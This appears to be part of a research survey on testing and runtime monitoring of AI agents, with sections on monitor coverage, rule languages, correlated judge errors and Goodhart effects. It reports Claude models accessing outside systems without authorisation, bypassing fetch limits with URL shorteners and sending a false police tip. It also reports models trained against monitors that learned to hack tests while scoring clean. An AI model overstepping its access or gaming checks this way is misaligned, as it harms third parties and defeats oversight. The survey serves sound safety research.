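More specific rules can reduce the false alarms if the trace contains the facts those rules check. For example, an agent in two AgentDojo runs might read its inbox, look up past transactions and send money. In the first run, the inbox contains an invoice from a supplier whose account number also appears in the past transactions. In the second, the account number appears only in an email the attacker wrote. A general rule about payments flags both runs because the agent calls the same tools in the same order.

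The researchers replaced that rule with one that flags a payment only if the payee has not appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. On the banking tasks, the new rule flagged 24.0% of benign runs, down from 44.0%, and 70.0% of successful attacks, down from 79.2%. It still stops too many legitimate payments, since people sometimes pay someone new. Anyone who can plant false entries in the trace can also mislead a monitor that uses a history-based rule.

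### When the alarm came

The monitor raised an alarm before the last harmful call in 52.4% of AgentDojo's successful attacks, at that call in 17.7%, and never in 29.9%. Early alarms gave a median of only one tool call of warning. In STAC, where the harmful step comes last, the monitor raised an early alarm in only 11.8% of chains and first raised one at the last step in 61.5%.

A gate can act on an alarm raised at the harmful call because it checks each call before it runs. A person reading alerts on a screen would be too late to stop that call, and would have to react quickly even if the alarm came one call earlier. The 52.4% figure may also overstate the monitor's performance. The rules flag any risky action without an approval, so an early alarm may concern an ordinary payment that came before the attack. If a gate stopped the run at that payment, it would prevent the harm for the wrong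 reason, and it would also stop legitimate runs that include similar payments.

### What a trace would need to record

Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues propose twelve fields that a harness should record for every event. For the cancellation of OBUT9V, they might hold the following:

| Fields | Content |
|---|---|
| `timestamp` | 15 May, 15:00 |
| `actor`, `tool`, `action` | The agent, `cancel_reservation`, a cancellation |
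| `object`, `recipient` | Reservation OBUT9V, the card that receives any refund |
| `source` | The lookup that returned the reservation |
| `approval_id`, `session_id` | The customer's yes to this cancellation, the conversation in which they gave it |
| `state_before`, `state_after` | Active, cancelled |
| `trust_domain` | The airline's database, as opposed to a customer's message |

The harness has this information when it calls a tool, so recording it takes little extra work. The existing attack benchmarks supply the tool and the action, and in some runs the object and the recipient, but none supplies the timestamp, the approval, the session, the two states or the trust domain. AgentDojo would also have to let its users reply, because otherwise a column for approvals would stay empty.

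Developers can run the same monitor before and after release only if the test and production harnesses both record these fields, and they must also check that the entries are correct. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) describes a program that matched each tool call in τ-bench's logs with its result by ID number. Most of the logs reuse ID numbers, so the program paired some completed actions with unrelated results. A monitor that relied on those pairs could classify a successful cancellation as failed.

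### Coverage gaps at Anthropic

A benchmark comes with a complete set of traces, but a company cannot assume it has one for its own agents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. As is usual in such tests, they ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models. Omitting those safeguards is reasonable in a sealed simulation meant to find out what a model can do, but here it meant that models acting on real systems had fewer safeguards than the released ones.

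Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three such incidents. The search missed other transcripts with internet access, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Those transcripts contained the fourth incident, from January.

The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The original gap was in which action routes the search covered, since no reviewer, human or AI, can catch a violation in a transcript that the search leaves out.

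The following month, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported four kinds of less serious cases. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal.

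These cases test different parts of a monitor's coverage. A URL shortener gives an existing page a second address, so an agent can use it to get past a limit that depends on the address. With the forms, the monitor is more likely to lack information, because a form on a real website and one in a realistic simulation can produce much the same tool call. Detection can also be slow. Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

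Anthropic has since responded in two ways. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that now looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier detects one, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. This gate gives evaluations some of the runtime enforcement they had lacked, but a rule about escapes would not necessarily stop a model from submitting a form on a website it had permission to visit. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after the October cases. That prevents any such action on live websites, but it also makes the tests less like real use.

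### How much an outsider can tell

The number of incidents a company reports is a weak measure of its monitoring coverage, because poor monitors may find very few. An outside reviewer therefore has to ask what the monitors would have caught if more incidents had occurred.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues, partly on the basis of monitoring, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models is low. An appendix distinguishes monitoring after the fact from measures that can block an action, such as sandboxes, code reviews and classifiers. The report acknowledges that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes, which would make test results a poor guide to their behaviour in use.

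METR published its assessment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. These doubts matter more as the models improve, because limited capabilities will no longer be a reason to consider the risk low.

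Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version of the report, which included examples Anthropic had withheld from the public. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. However, the reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight and based only on that document, so they assessed Anthropic's account of its monitors without running the monitors themselves.

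## Can tests and runtime gates be built from one requirement?

Developers can write a requirement down once and derive both the test cases and the runtime rules from it. This is one way to catch more of the violations that a test suite misses because no case provokes them, or that a monitor misses because no rule covers them. When the tests and the monitor disagree, developers can check both against the requirement, and when the requirement changes, they know which cases and rules to update.

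Microsoft (2026) released two open-source tools for this purpose in June. ASSERT (Adaptive Spec-driven Scoring for Evaluation and Regression Testing) generates tests from written requirements. Agent Control Specification (ACS) is a format for rules that a program applies while an agent runs. Microsoft developed ACS because companies tend to scatter such rules across prompts, application code and content classifiers. Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* applies both tools to a demonstration customer-support agent for a bank.

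### A gate that covered only deposits

The bank requires verified authorisation before anyone reads or changes a record in a sensitive risk tier. A risk tier is a label, such as "VIP" or "restricted", that the bank attaches to a customer or an account. The requirement is not specific to any product, so it applies to deposits, loans, brokerage accounts and client records.

ASSERT turned the requirement into tests in three steps:

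1. It divided the requirement into categories of behaviour, which a developer can review.
2. It generated customer conversations that varied the type of record, the request and the pressure on the agent.
3. It ran the real agent on these conversations and recorded its model calls and tool calls, so that a judge could check the trace.

The judge needs the trace because the requirement, like the airline's rule about looking up a booking before cancelling it, is about order.

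The tests showed that the agent's existing authorisation gate covered only deposit accounts. The gate ran on the server, applied a fixed rule and had passed its own tests, and it covered new VIP deposit accounts automatically. But the developers had added the loan, brokerage and client-record services later, and none of these called the gate. When users asked the agent to skip authorisation before preparing a loan modification, it sometimes complied.

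To close the gap, Microsoft wrote a rule in Rego, one of the policy languages that Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* supports. For reading records, the rule comes down to this:

refuse = the tool reads records AND the record's risk tier is "high net worth", "VIP" or "restricted"

The rule runs after the tool has fetched the record, because only then is the risk tier known. Every service supplies this field, and the rule applies whichever service the record came from, so it protects loans and client records without extra code. However, it treats a record with no risk tier as "standard" and lets it through, so the original gap would reopen if the bank added a fifth service whose records lacked the field. The bank could refuse such records instead, but this would wrongly block some of them.

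The rule is also stricter than the requirement because it has no exception for a person with verified authorisation. The refusal message instead directs everyone to a separate review portal. This change makes the requirement easier to enforce, but it suits the bank only if the portal works.

Microsoft ran three versions of the agent on the same 72 prompts. The original agent broke the requirement in 8% of cases, an agent with a more defensive prompt in 6%, and the agent with the ACS rule in none. The difference between 8% and 6% is about two cases, which could easily be chance. None of the three versions mishandled a legitimate request.

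### When there is no field to check

The agent's other weakness was coercion by customers who claimed unverified authority and pressed it to act on their claims. Their requests were otherwise well formed, and no field in the data separated them from legitimate ones, so Microsoft could not write a rule like the one for risk tiers. The agent's prompt already warned that authentication (knowing who someone is) is different from authorisation (knowing what they may do), and a filter looked for suspicious keywords.

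Microsoft compared this agent with two alternatives on 120 new cases. One had a hardened prompt and the other had an ACS gate that used a classifier. Both alternatives eliminated the forbidden behaviour, but the agent with the hardened prompt wrongly refused or otherwise mishandled 47% of legitimate requests. The agent with the classifier still mishandled 27%, the same share as the bank's original agent, so the classifier stopped the violations without increasing the errors on legitimate requests.

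Microsoft generated all these synthetic cases with its own tool for its own demonstration agent. It presents the results as an illustration of the method and doesn't claim to show how often such failures happen in production.

The tests and the gate in this design share only the requirement. ASSERT turned it into test conversations and a judge's criteria, and developers separately wrote a rule from it for the gate. Some other systems share more, and some share less.

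### Rules written by hand or for a single task

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, created a small language for runtime rules. Each rule names an event, a condition and a response:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", so the agent has to ask the user before it transfers money to anyone outside the user's family. Other possible responses are to stop, run a predefined action or have the agent's language model reconsider.

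This rule is easy to read, but much of its meaning is in `is_to_family_member`, a function that someone has to write separately. In Wang and colleagues' example, the user asks the agent to send $100 to Bob, who is the user's son. If a new colleague is also called Bob and the function compares only first names, the rule will look right but the money could go to the colleague.

For their main tests, Wang and colleagues wrote the rules by hand from the risk descriptions in existing benchmarks. In a simulated household, the rules stopped every hazardous task, while the agent's success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. The rules and the test cases came from the same descriptions, so this result shows that the language can express those risks but is weak evidence about hazards that nobody described.

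The rules for a coding agent flagged 333 programs, but Wang and colleagues allowed 58 after inspection because they could do no harm. A gate that automatically stopped flagged programs would have blocked all 58. Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules from a few examples. For the household agent, 95.56% of the actions these rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 70.96% of the hazards.

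*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that writes most of its rules after the user has set a task. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. A language model writes a policy that allows only a search for that email. The list asks the agent to post a summary of recent emails on Slack, a messaging service, so the model proposes adding permission to read emails and post messages. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model proposes limiting posts to that name.

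Before a new policy P′ replaces the old policy P, a solver (a program that decides logical formulas) checks whether

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

where A(P) is the set of tool calls that P allows. If the condition holds, the update only removes permissions and takes effect automatically. Otherwise, it needs approval. If one of the emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the inbox, the model may be fooled into proposing that permission, but the solver will classify the update as an expansion.

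Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, the collection of planted instructions that Kekatos and colleagues also used. Shi and colleagues had set Progent to approve every expansion of permissions, to simulate a careless user. The protection therefore came from the policies that the language model wrote, and the solver's check was largely untested. That check guarantees that no permission is added without approval, but it can't establish that the first policy suited the task.

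Companies can add fixed, handwritten policies that the task policies cannot override. These guarantees depend on the policies being correct and complete, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that writing them by hand is error-prone.

### Policies compiled before release

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) derives its rules from long policy documents. Before release, GPT-4o extracts each policy with its definitions and scope, translates it into temporal logic, splits vague rules into concrete ones and merges duplicates. Experts may then correct the result. At runtime, another language-model agent collects the rules that apply to the proposed action, uses tools to establish the relevant facts and runs code to check each rule.

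The system may allow an action that breaks a rule. Each rule has a weight, learned from real or simulated interactions, and the system uses the weights to estimate how safe the situation would be with and without the action. It allows the action if the difference is at least a threshold that the operator sets. Chen and colleagues chose weights because some extracted rules may be inaccurate, and enforcing all of them absolutely would cause many false alarms. However, other rules can outweigh a correct rule that has a low weight. In their tests, the system detected 90.1% of rule violations with a false-positive rate of 4.8%.

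*PolicyGuide*, which reduced skipped lookups in the airline simulation, compiles each policy into a graph of the steps a conversation should follow. GPT 5.4 generates the graph. A program then checks, for example, that the agent can reach every step and that every tool that changes data has an authorisation step. The researchers compared the graphs with the policies by hand and made no changes. At runtime, a language model finds the first step in the graph that the conversation has not satisfied and tells the agent what to do next.

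Across airline, retail and telecom tasks, this raised the average chance of succeeding on all four attempts from 0.42 to 0.62. When the researchers gave the same runtime model the original policy text instead of the graph, the score on 40 telecom tasks was 0.35, compared with 0.675 with the graph. Part of the difference may come from tracking the agent's position, which the version without a graph could not do. The gate is only advisory. It blocks an unauthorised write once after each customer message, but lets the call through if the agent immediately repeats it.

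*VeriGuard* (2025) comes closest to the Simplex pattern of a proof tied to a runtime switch. According to Dantas and colleagues, this Google system generates a policy and verifies it offline, then uses it to filter the agent's actions. The company must be able to specify the policy fully in advance. As in Simplex, the proof covers only what is in the formal specification.

### One checker for recorded and live traces

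A skill is a reusable package of instructions, scripts and tools for an agent, usually with written conditions of use. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, compile those conditions into rules about the whole trace. One of their examples is a set of skills that help a self-driving car recognise moving objects. The requirement is that an agent must validate certain intermediate results before another skill uses them:

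G((needs_validation(x) ∧ use(x)) → once valid(x))

In a recorded run, the agent estimated the camera's motion and used the estimate to mark the moving objects without validating it first. It then validated the final output, which had the right format. Each call was acceptable on its own, so a gate that checked each call separately would have found nothing wrong. VIGIL's rule requires the estimate itself to be validated, so validating a different file does not satisfy it.

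VIGIL can use the same checker to read a recorded trace during testing or to block the next call during live use. If a later step could still meet a requirement, VIGIL waits until the run ends before it checks that requirement. On 152 labelled runs, it found 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. But VIGIL compiles the rules from the actions and values that appear in each run, so the compiled rules can differ between a test and live use even if the written conditions stay the same.

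In *AgentPolicyForge*, tests and runtime gates share the process that creates the checks. A template such as "each transfer must not exceed $500" comes with a small program that compares the proposed amount with the limit. The researchers generated requests meant to produce compliant or violating calls, ran them in simulated environments and labelled the results. They trained a guard model on calls from 698 scenarios and tested it on calls from another 254.

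In familiar kinds of scenario, the trained guard let violating calls through in 8.22% of attack episodes and blocked at least one call in 7.48% of legitimate episodes. The guard is useful when a company's policy exists only in ordinary language. If the small program exists and has the facts it needs before the call, the company can use the program itself as the gate.

A test can be built like a gate without being ready for use as one. In *ADMITBench*, Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026) evaluate advice on running industrial plants by putting each proposed action through a series of hard checks. An action that fails any check gets no score, however good the diagnosis behind it. But they restrict the system to offline evaluation and do not offer it as a protection layer for a real plant.

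The designs compare as follows:

| System | Checked before release | Checked at runtime | Does the same artefact do both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASSERT and ACS | The agent, on generated conversations | Tool calls, by a rule or classifier | No, only the written requirement is shared |
| AgentSpec | The rules, if developers choose to test them | The agent's actions, against the rules | Only if developers run the rules on test traces |
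| Progent | Any fixed policies, by their authors | Each call, and each change to the policy | No, since most rules are written for a live task |
| ShieldAgent | The extracted rules, by a model and perhaps experts | Each action, against weighted rules | The rules carry over, but they do not score the agent before release |
| PolicyGuide | The graph, by a program and by people | The conversation, by a model that uses the graph | The graph carries over, with a different checker |
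| VeriGuard | The policy, by proof | Each action, against that policy | Yes, the verified policy becomes the gate |
| VIGIL | Recorded traces | The trace so far and the next call | Yes, except that it compiles the rules for each run |
| AgentPolicyForge | The guard, on separate test scenarios | Each call, by the guard or a small program | The small program can do both, but the guard does not label the tests |

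### Translation is the weak step

In each of these designs, a person or a language model has to translate ordinary language into a form a program can check. Dantas and colleagues identify this step as the bottleneck. They report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a planning language had the right meaning.

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark. A language model reads a description of a puzzle, such as a request to turn several stacks of blocks upside down, and writes the starting position and the goal in the Planning Domain Definition Language. A program then converts the answer and a correct version into graphs and compares them, so that two different ways of writing the same puzzle count as equal.

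Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% were valid code and 94.4% described a puzzle that a planning program could solve, but only 24.8% described the puzzle in the text. Gemma 2 27B had the best result, 34.2%, after extra training on the task. A developer who checked only that the code ran and produced a plan would have accepted nearly all of GPT-4o's translations.

These percentages are a poor guide to current models. They come from 2024, and the puzzles involve blocks, balls and floor tiles instead of company policies. Some errors were also about form, such as adding object types that the puzzle did not use. The models often made this mistake, and their scores rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored it. Dantas and colleagues therefore give the finding their lowest grade of certainty.

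The gap between valid code and correct meaning will probably persist after these figures are out of date. Dantas and colleagues found the same gap in translations into temporal logic. Over 90% of the formulas were well formed, but no study reported an error rate for meaning below 10% on open-ended tasks. If a formula is wrong, a program that verifies plans in advance can approve an unsafe plan, and a runtime gate can let it run.

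### How tests and gate can be wrong together

Suppose the bank uses a language model to turn its requirement into a formal rule, then generates both its tests and its gate from that rule. If the model's rule mistakenly checks authentication instead of authorisation, it lets anyone who has logged in read a sensitive record.

| Who asks for a VIP's loan record | What the bank wants | Expected result in the tests | What the gate does |
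|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who has not logged in | Block | Block | Block |
| The VIP's adviser, logged in and authorised | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Another customer, logged in | Block | Allow | Allow |

The gate passes every test, as the airline's gate would if its tests came from rules without the insurance clause. Adding more test cases from the same rule would not reveal the mistake.

If the bank had generated the tests directly from its original sentence, the third case would probably have failed, and someone would have had to find out why. Microsoft found the gap in the deposit gate the same way. The gate and its own tests covered only deposits, but ASSERT generated tests from a requirement that didn't name a product.

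Tests and gates can be built from the same written requirement and still reveal translation errors in each other, as long as each is translated from it separately. The two translations may still share some errors, for example if the same language model produces both.

### Finding the errors

People who know the policy can review the rules, and their review needs to cover functions like `is_to_family_member`. Reading formulas is slow and most policy experts are not trained for it, so judging individual cases is easier. For AgentPolicyForge, reviewers approved every test label, and a separate blind review matched the labels in 98 of 100 episodes. But the researchers had already discarded the cases on which their program could not reach a verdict, and some of those may have been ambiguous cases, where translation is hardest.

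Shi and colleagues use Progent's solver to compare an old policy with a new one. A company could also use it to compare two independent translations of one requirement, which would direct reviewers to likely mistakes. If one translation allows a call that the other blocks, the solver can produce such a call as an example. For the bank, this might be a logged-in customer requesting someone else's loan record. A compliance officer could decide whether to allow that call without reading either formula. The method works only for rules that a solver can handle, and it cannot reveal an error that both translations contain.

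Developers can also have someone write tests from the requirement without seeing the rules. Microsoft recommends finalizing the test cases before comparing remedies, and including cases that weren't used to design the remedies. Otherwise, a developer can adjust a rule until it handles the known examples but learn little about how it will handle the next customer.

The tests need cases the gate must allow as well as cases it must block. In Microsoft's coercion experiment, the hardened prompt and the classifier both scored 0% on forbidden behaviour, so only the legitimate requests showed which was better. AgentPolicyForge has 535 cases of each kind in its main test set. All its violating cases use permitted tools, so a guard cannot pass by learning a list of forbidden tools.

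Pairs of cases that differ in one relevant fact are especially useful. One benchmark in Wang and colleagues' experiments pairs an instruction to pour water onto a laptop with one to pour it onto a houseplant. A gate that blocks both is probably blocking all pouring, whatever the target. For the bank, the adviser and the other customer would make a similar pair, since both have logged in but only one has authorisation.

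A requirement can be wrong even when the tests and rules translate it faithfully. Li and colleagues ran VIGIL on 216 executions of published skills and confirmed 34 violations. One violation led them to a defect in the written specifications of NVIDIA's skills, concerning how the skills work together. They reported the defect, and the maintainer acknowledged it. Comparing tests with rules would not have exposed it, because both would have been based on the same faulty specification.

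## Does using one check for both purposes weaken the evidence?

Using one check both to approve an agent before deployment and to enforce a requirement at runtime can weaken the evidence, even if the requirement is right. The runtime check may miss the same failures that the evaluation missed. The developer may also have used the check to improve the agent, in which case a good score partly reflects tuning to the check.

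### What a second check adds

Suppose an airline's evaluation misses 10% of the kinds of violation its agent commits, and its gate also misses 10%. If their errors are independent, 1% (0.1 × 0.1) get past both, compared with 10% if the airline uses the same check for both. The developer repairs the violations that the evaluation finds, but a gate running the same check cannot detect the ones that the check missed in testing. The gate still stops detectable violations that no test conversation provoked.

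Most pairs of checks fall between these extremes. If each check misses a share p of violations, and ρ is the correlation between their misses (0 if they are independent, 1 if they are identical), then

missed by both = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With p = 10%, a correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%, more than five times what independence predicts.

### Programs that fail together

In N-version programming, separate people write the same program, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. Software engineers once hoped that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

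Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a program they trusted.

The programs were very reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, compared with about 127 expected if failures were independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California failed 936 times. They failed together 325 times, compared with about two expected by chance.

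About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0° or 180°, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which had already been corrected during earlier use.

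Supporters of N-version programming disputed the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it. The study concluded only that extra versions may add less reliability than the assumption of independence predicts, not that they are useless. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) added that minor differences in how people develop the programs would probably do little to prevent shared failures.

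Developers can now ask coding agents to write both the program that scores the tests and the rules for the gate. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with such agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the initial tests. In the million further tests, two or more of these 48 failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The most common mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them. Programs written in different languages by different companies' agents made this mistake.

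Redundancy still helped. The average program failed 387 times, while the average group of three, deciding by majority vote, failed 131 times. The worst program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times. Voting corrects a mistake that only one program in the group makes, but not a mistake that two of the three share.

### Judges built on similar models

LLM judges have more in common than those students did, since their developers often train them on similar text by similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the wrong answers. Models from the same company shared errors more often, but so did accurate models from different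 companies.

If a judge would give the same wrong answer as the agent, it marks the agent's answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same provider. An airline that uses one model for the agent, the test judge and the gate therefore risks the same mistake about its policy in all three.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared errors among judges that had to pick the better of two responses. They summarise a panel of n judges, whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, by its effective size:

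effective size = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The main panel of ten judges used five small open-weight models, each with two styles of prompt. The average correlation between judges was 0.21, so together they provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were much more accurate, at 91–93%. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The three therefore had an effective size of 1.4 independent models. The errors of a leading model and a small open-weight one had a correlation of only 0.07.

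The following table applies these correlations to the airline's two checks, on the assumption that each misses 10% of violations.

| The two checks | Correlation | Violations that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 1.0% |
| A leading model and a small open-weight one | 0.07 | 1.6% |
| Leading models from different companies | 0.56 | 6.0% |
| The same check twice | 1 | 10.0% |

The second row is too optimistic, because a small model would probably miss far more than 10%. In the study, small models given the same kind of prompt as the leading ones were right only 66% of the time. Adding them to a panel of three leading models doubled the panel's effective size, but on one dataset the majority vote of the leading models alone (93.3% accurate) was still slightly better than that of the mixed panel (91.5%). Choosing between responses is also a different task from spotting a forbidden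 cancellation, so an airline would have to measure the correlation for its own checks.

Changing the type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares LLM judges with cheaper, faster systems called decision models and finds that the two made many of the same errors. Passing a case from one to the other brought only small gains.

Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware designers create diversity deliberately rather than relying on chance. The designers identify how several parts could fail together, then change the design to prevent it. The airline could similarly give its two checks different evidence. A gate that looks up the booking date in the database has different weaknesses from a judge that reads the date in the conversation. If two judges instead read the same shortened transcript, both would lack an order status that the transcript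 left out.

### When the score becomes the target

The second problem arises even if the check is good when the developer first uses it. Suppose an agent commits 100 violations in 10,000 conversations, and a monitor flags 90 of them. The developer trains the agent until the monitor flags none. If only the ten missed violations remain, the agent is much better, but the monitor now misses every violation the agent still commits. If training has also replaced some flagged violations with unflagged ones, there might be 50 left, and the monitor would still flag none of them, so it would stop none if used as a gate.

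This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law this familiar form. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts the original observation by the economist Charles Goodhart, that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to break down once policymakers used them for control.

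The damage depends on how the measure errs. Suppose that

score = true quality + error

Choosing the version with the highest score favours both versions that are very good and versions whose scores greatly overstate their quality. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimisation remains useful if extreme quality is more common than extreme error. As extreme errors become relatively more common, further optimisation first stops helping and can then make the true result worse. A developer usually cannot tell from the score whether further optimisation is helping, having no effect or doing harm.

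### Reusing the test data

Reused test cases cause a similar problem even if the scoring is perfect. Suppose a developer tries ten versions of a prompt on the same 50 tasks, and the agent has a 50% chance of passing each task whichever version it uses. The best of the ten will score about 61% on average, purely by chance, so reporting that score would overstate how well the agent performs.

Statisticians guard against this with a holdout, which is data they set aside while building a model and use only to test it. In practice, analysts test on the holdout, change the model and test again. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates the effect of this reuse with 10,000 meaningless, randomly generated attributes and a label that was in effect a coin toss, so no method could predict it more than half the time. An imaginary analyst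 discarded any attribute whose correlation with the label in the training data did not hold up in the holdout, then selected the 500 that correlated best in the training data. The resulting model was over 63% accurate on both the training data and the holdout, but it would be right only half the time on fresh data.

Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the holdout:

1. The analyst submits a model, and the program compares its average result on the training data with its average on the holdout.
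2. If the two are close, the program returns the training result, so the analyst learns only that it held up.
3. If they differ by more than a threshold, the program returns the holdout result with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

Dwork and colleagues prove that the answers stay accurate for a very large number of questions, provided that the analyst overfits only a limited number of times. The guarantee needs a large holdout, and a suite of 50 airline tasks is far too small. On a single run of that suite, chance alone typically moves a 50% pass rate by about seven percentage points. Even so, a small suite loses some of its value as evidence each time a developer sees a score and acts on it.

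Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes automatic optimisers that spent several months rewriting prompts for contract analysis, compliance review and code assessment, keeping the versions that scored best. One optimiser, meant to improve a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, replaced the judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The test program could no longer read the judge's answers and recorded a 3 each time. Because 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's earlier ratings had been, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the placeholder.

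In another case, the pass rate was 100% but the true capability was 68%, because the test environment contained the answers. In a third, a wrong label in the reference data led the optimiser to delete correct compliance rules. An ordinary evaluation would contain the same flaws, but they would cause scattered errors. Wahi argues that an optimiser finds such flaws and builds on them.

### Monitors in the training reward

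Reinforcement learning puts far more pressure on a monitor than comparing a few prompts does. Some developers subtract a monitor's suspicion score from the reward to discourage the model from earning reward without doing the intended task, which is called reward hacking. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) tested whether a low score after such training shows that the model behaves well.

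Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, was trained on programming problems. Its reward depended on one test that it could read, so it could earn the reward by writing code that passed the test without solving the problem. Two other tests, not used in training, showed when this had happened.

Before training, the researchers tested four monitors on recorded outputs. One, an LLM judge, did no better than chance, so they left it out. The other three ranked a random hacking output as more suspicious than a random honest one 73–78% of the time. One of these was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The other two, called SCL and Cut, estimated how early in its written reasoning the model had settled on an answer. Settling early was a possible sign of hacking because the shortcut was available from the start. The researchers trained the model three times with each monitor,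 changing only the random seed between runs.

| Monitor in the reward | Median SCL or Cut score after training | Outputs that hacked, in each run |
|---|---|---|
| None (one run) | 1 | 98% |
| Probe | 1 in every run | 95%, 96%, 97% |
| SCL | 0 in every run | 16%, 88%, 94% |
| Cut | 0 in every run | 9%, 13%, 93% |

With SCL and Cut, the median score was zero whether the model hacked in 9% of its outputs or in 94%. The average score was no better a guide, since the Cut run with the most hacking had the lowest average of the Cut runs. Only the tests that the researchers had kept out of training distinguished runs with little hacking from runs with a lot.

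The probe failed for a different reason. The researchers had validated it on activations at the end of the model's code, but training used activations from a later point in the text, where the probe's score was almost zero from the first recorded step. Of the five parts of a check, the evidence had changed while the decision procedure stayed the same. The probe's preliminary result therefore did not show whether it would be useful in training.

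Three runs per monitor are too few to estimate how often each outcome occurs, and results from one small model on one kind of task may not hold for others. But the runs do show that very different behaviour can receive the same reassuring score. An airline that trains its agent against a gate should therefore not treat a week without blocked calls as proof of compliance.

A second LLM judge may not reveal the problem. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports an experiment in which models trained with a judge that reasons before it answers learned to produce outputs that also misled other LLM judges. Training against one judge had taught the models to exploit weaknesses that the other judges shared.

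Using one check for both purposes does not inevitably weaken the evidence. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained models with a monitor that read their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before an answer. A model rewarded for satisfying both the task and the monitor learned to satisfy the monitor while continuing to hack. This happened less when the researchers added a reward for reasoning that makes the model's output easier to predict. But they found that reasoning can become less revealing even without pressure on it, so keeping the monitor out of training does not guarantee that it will keep working.

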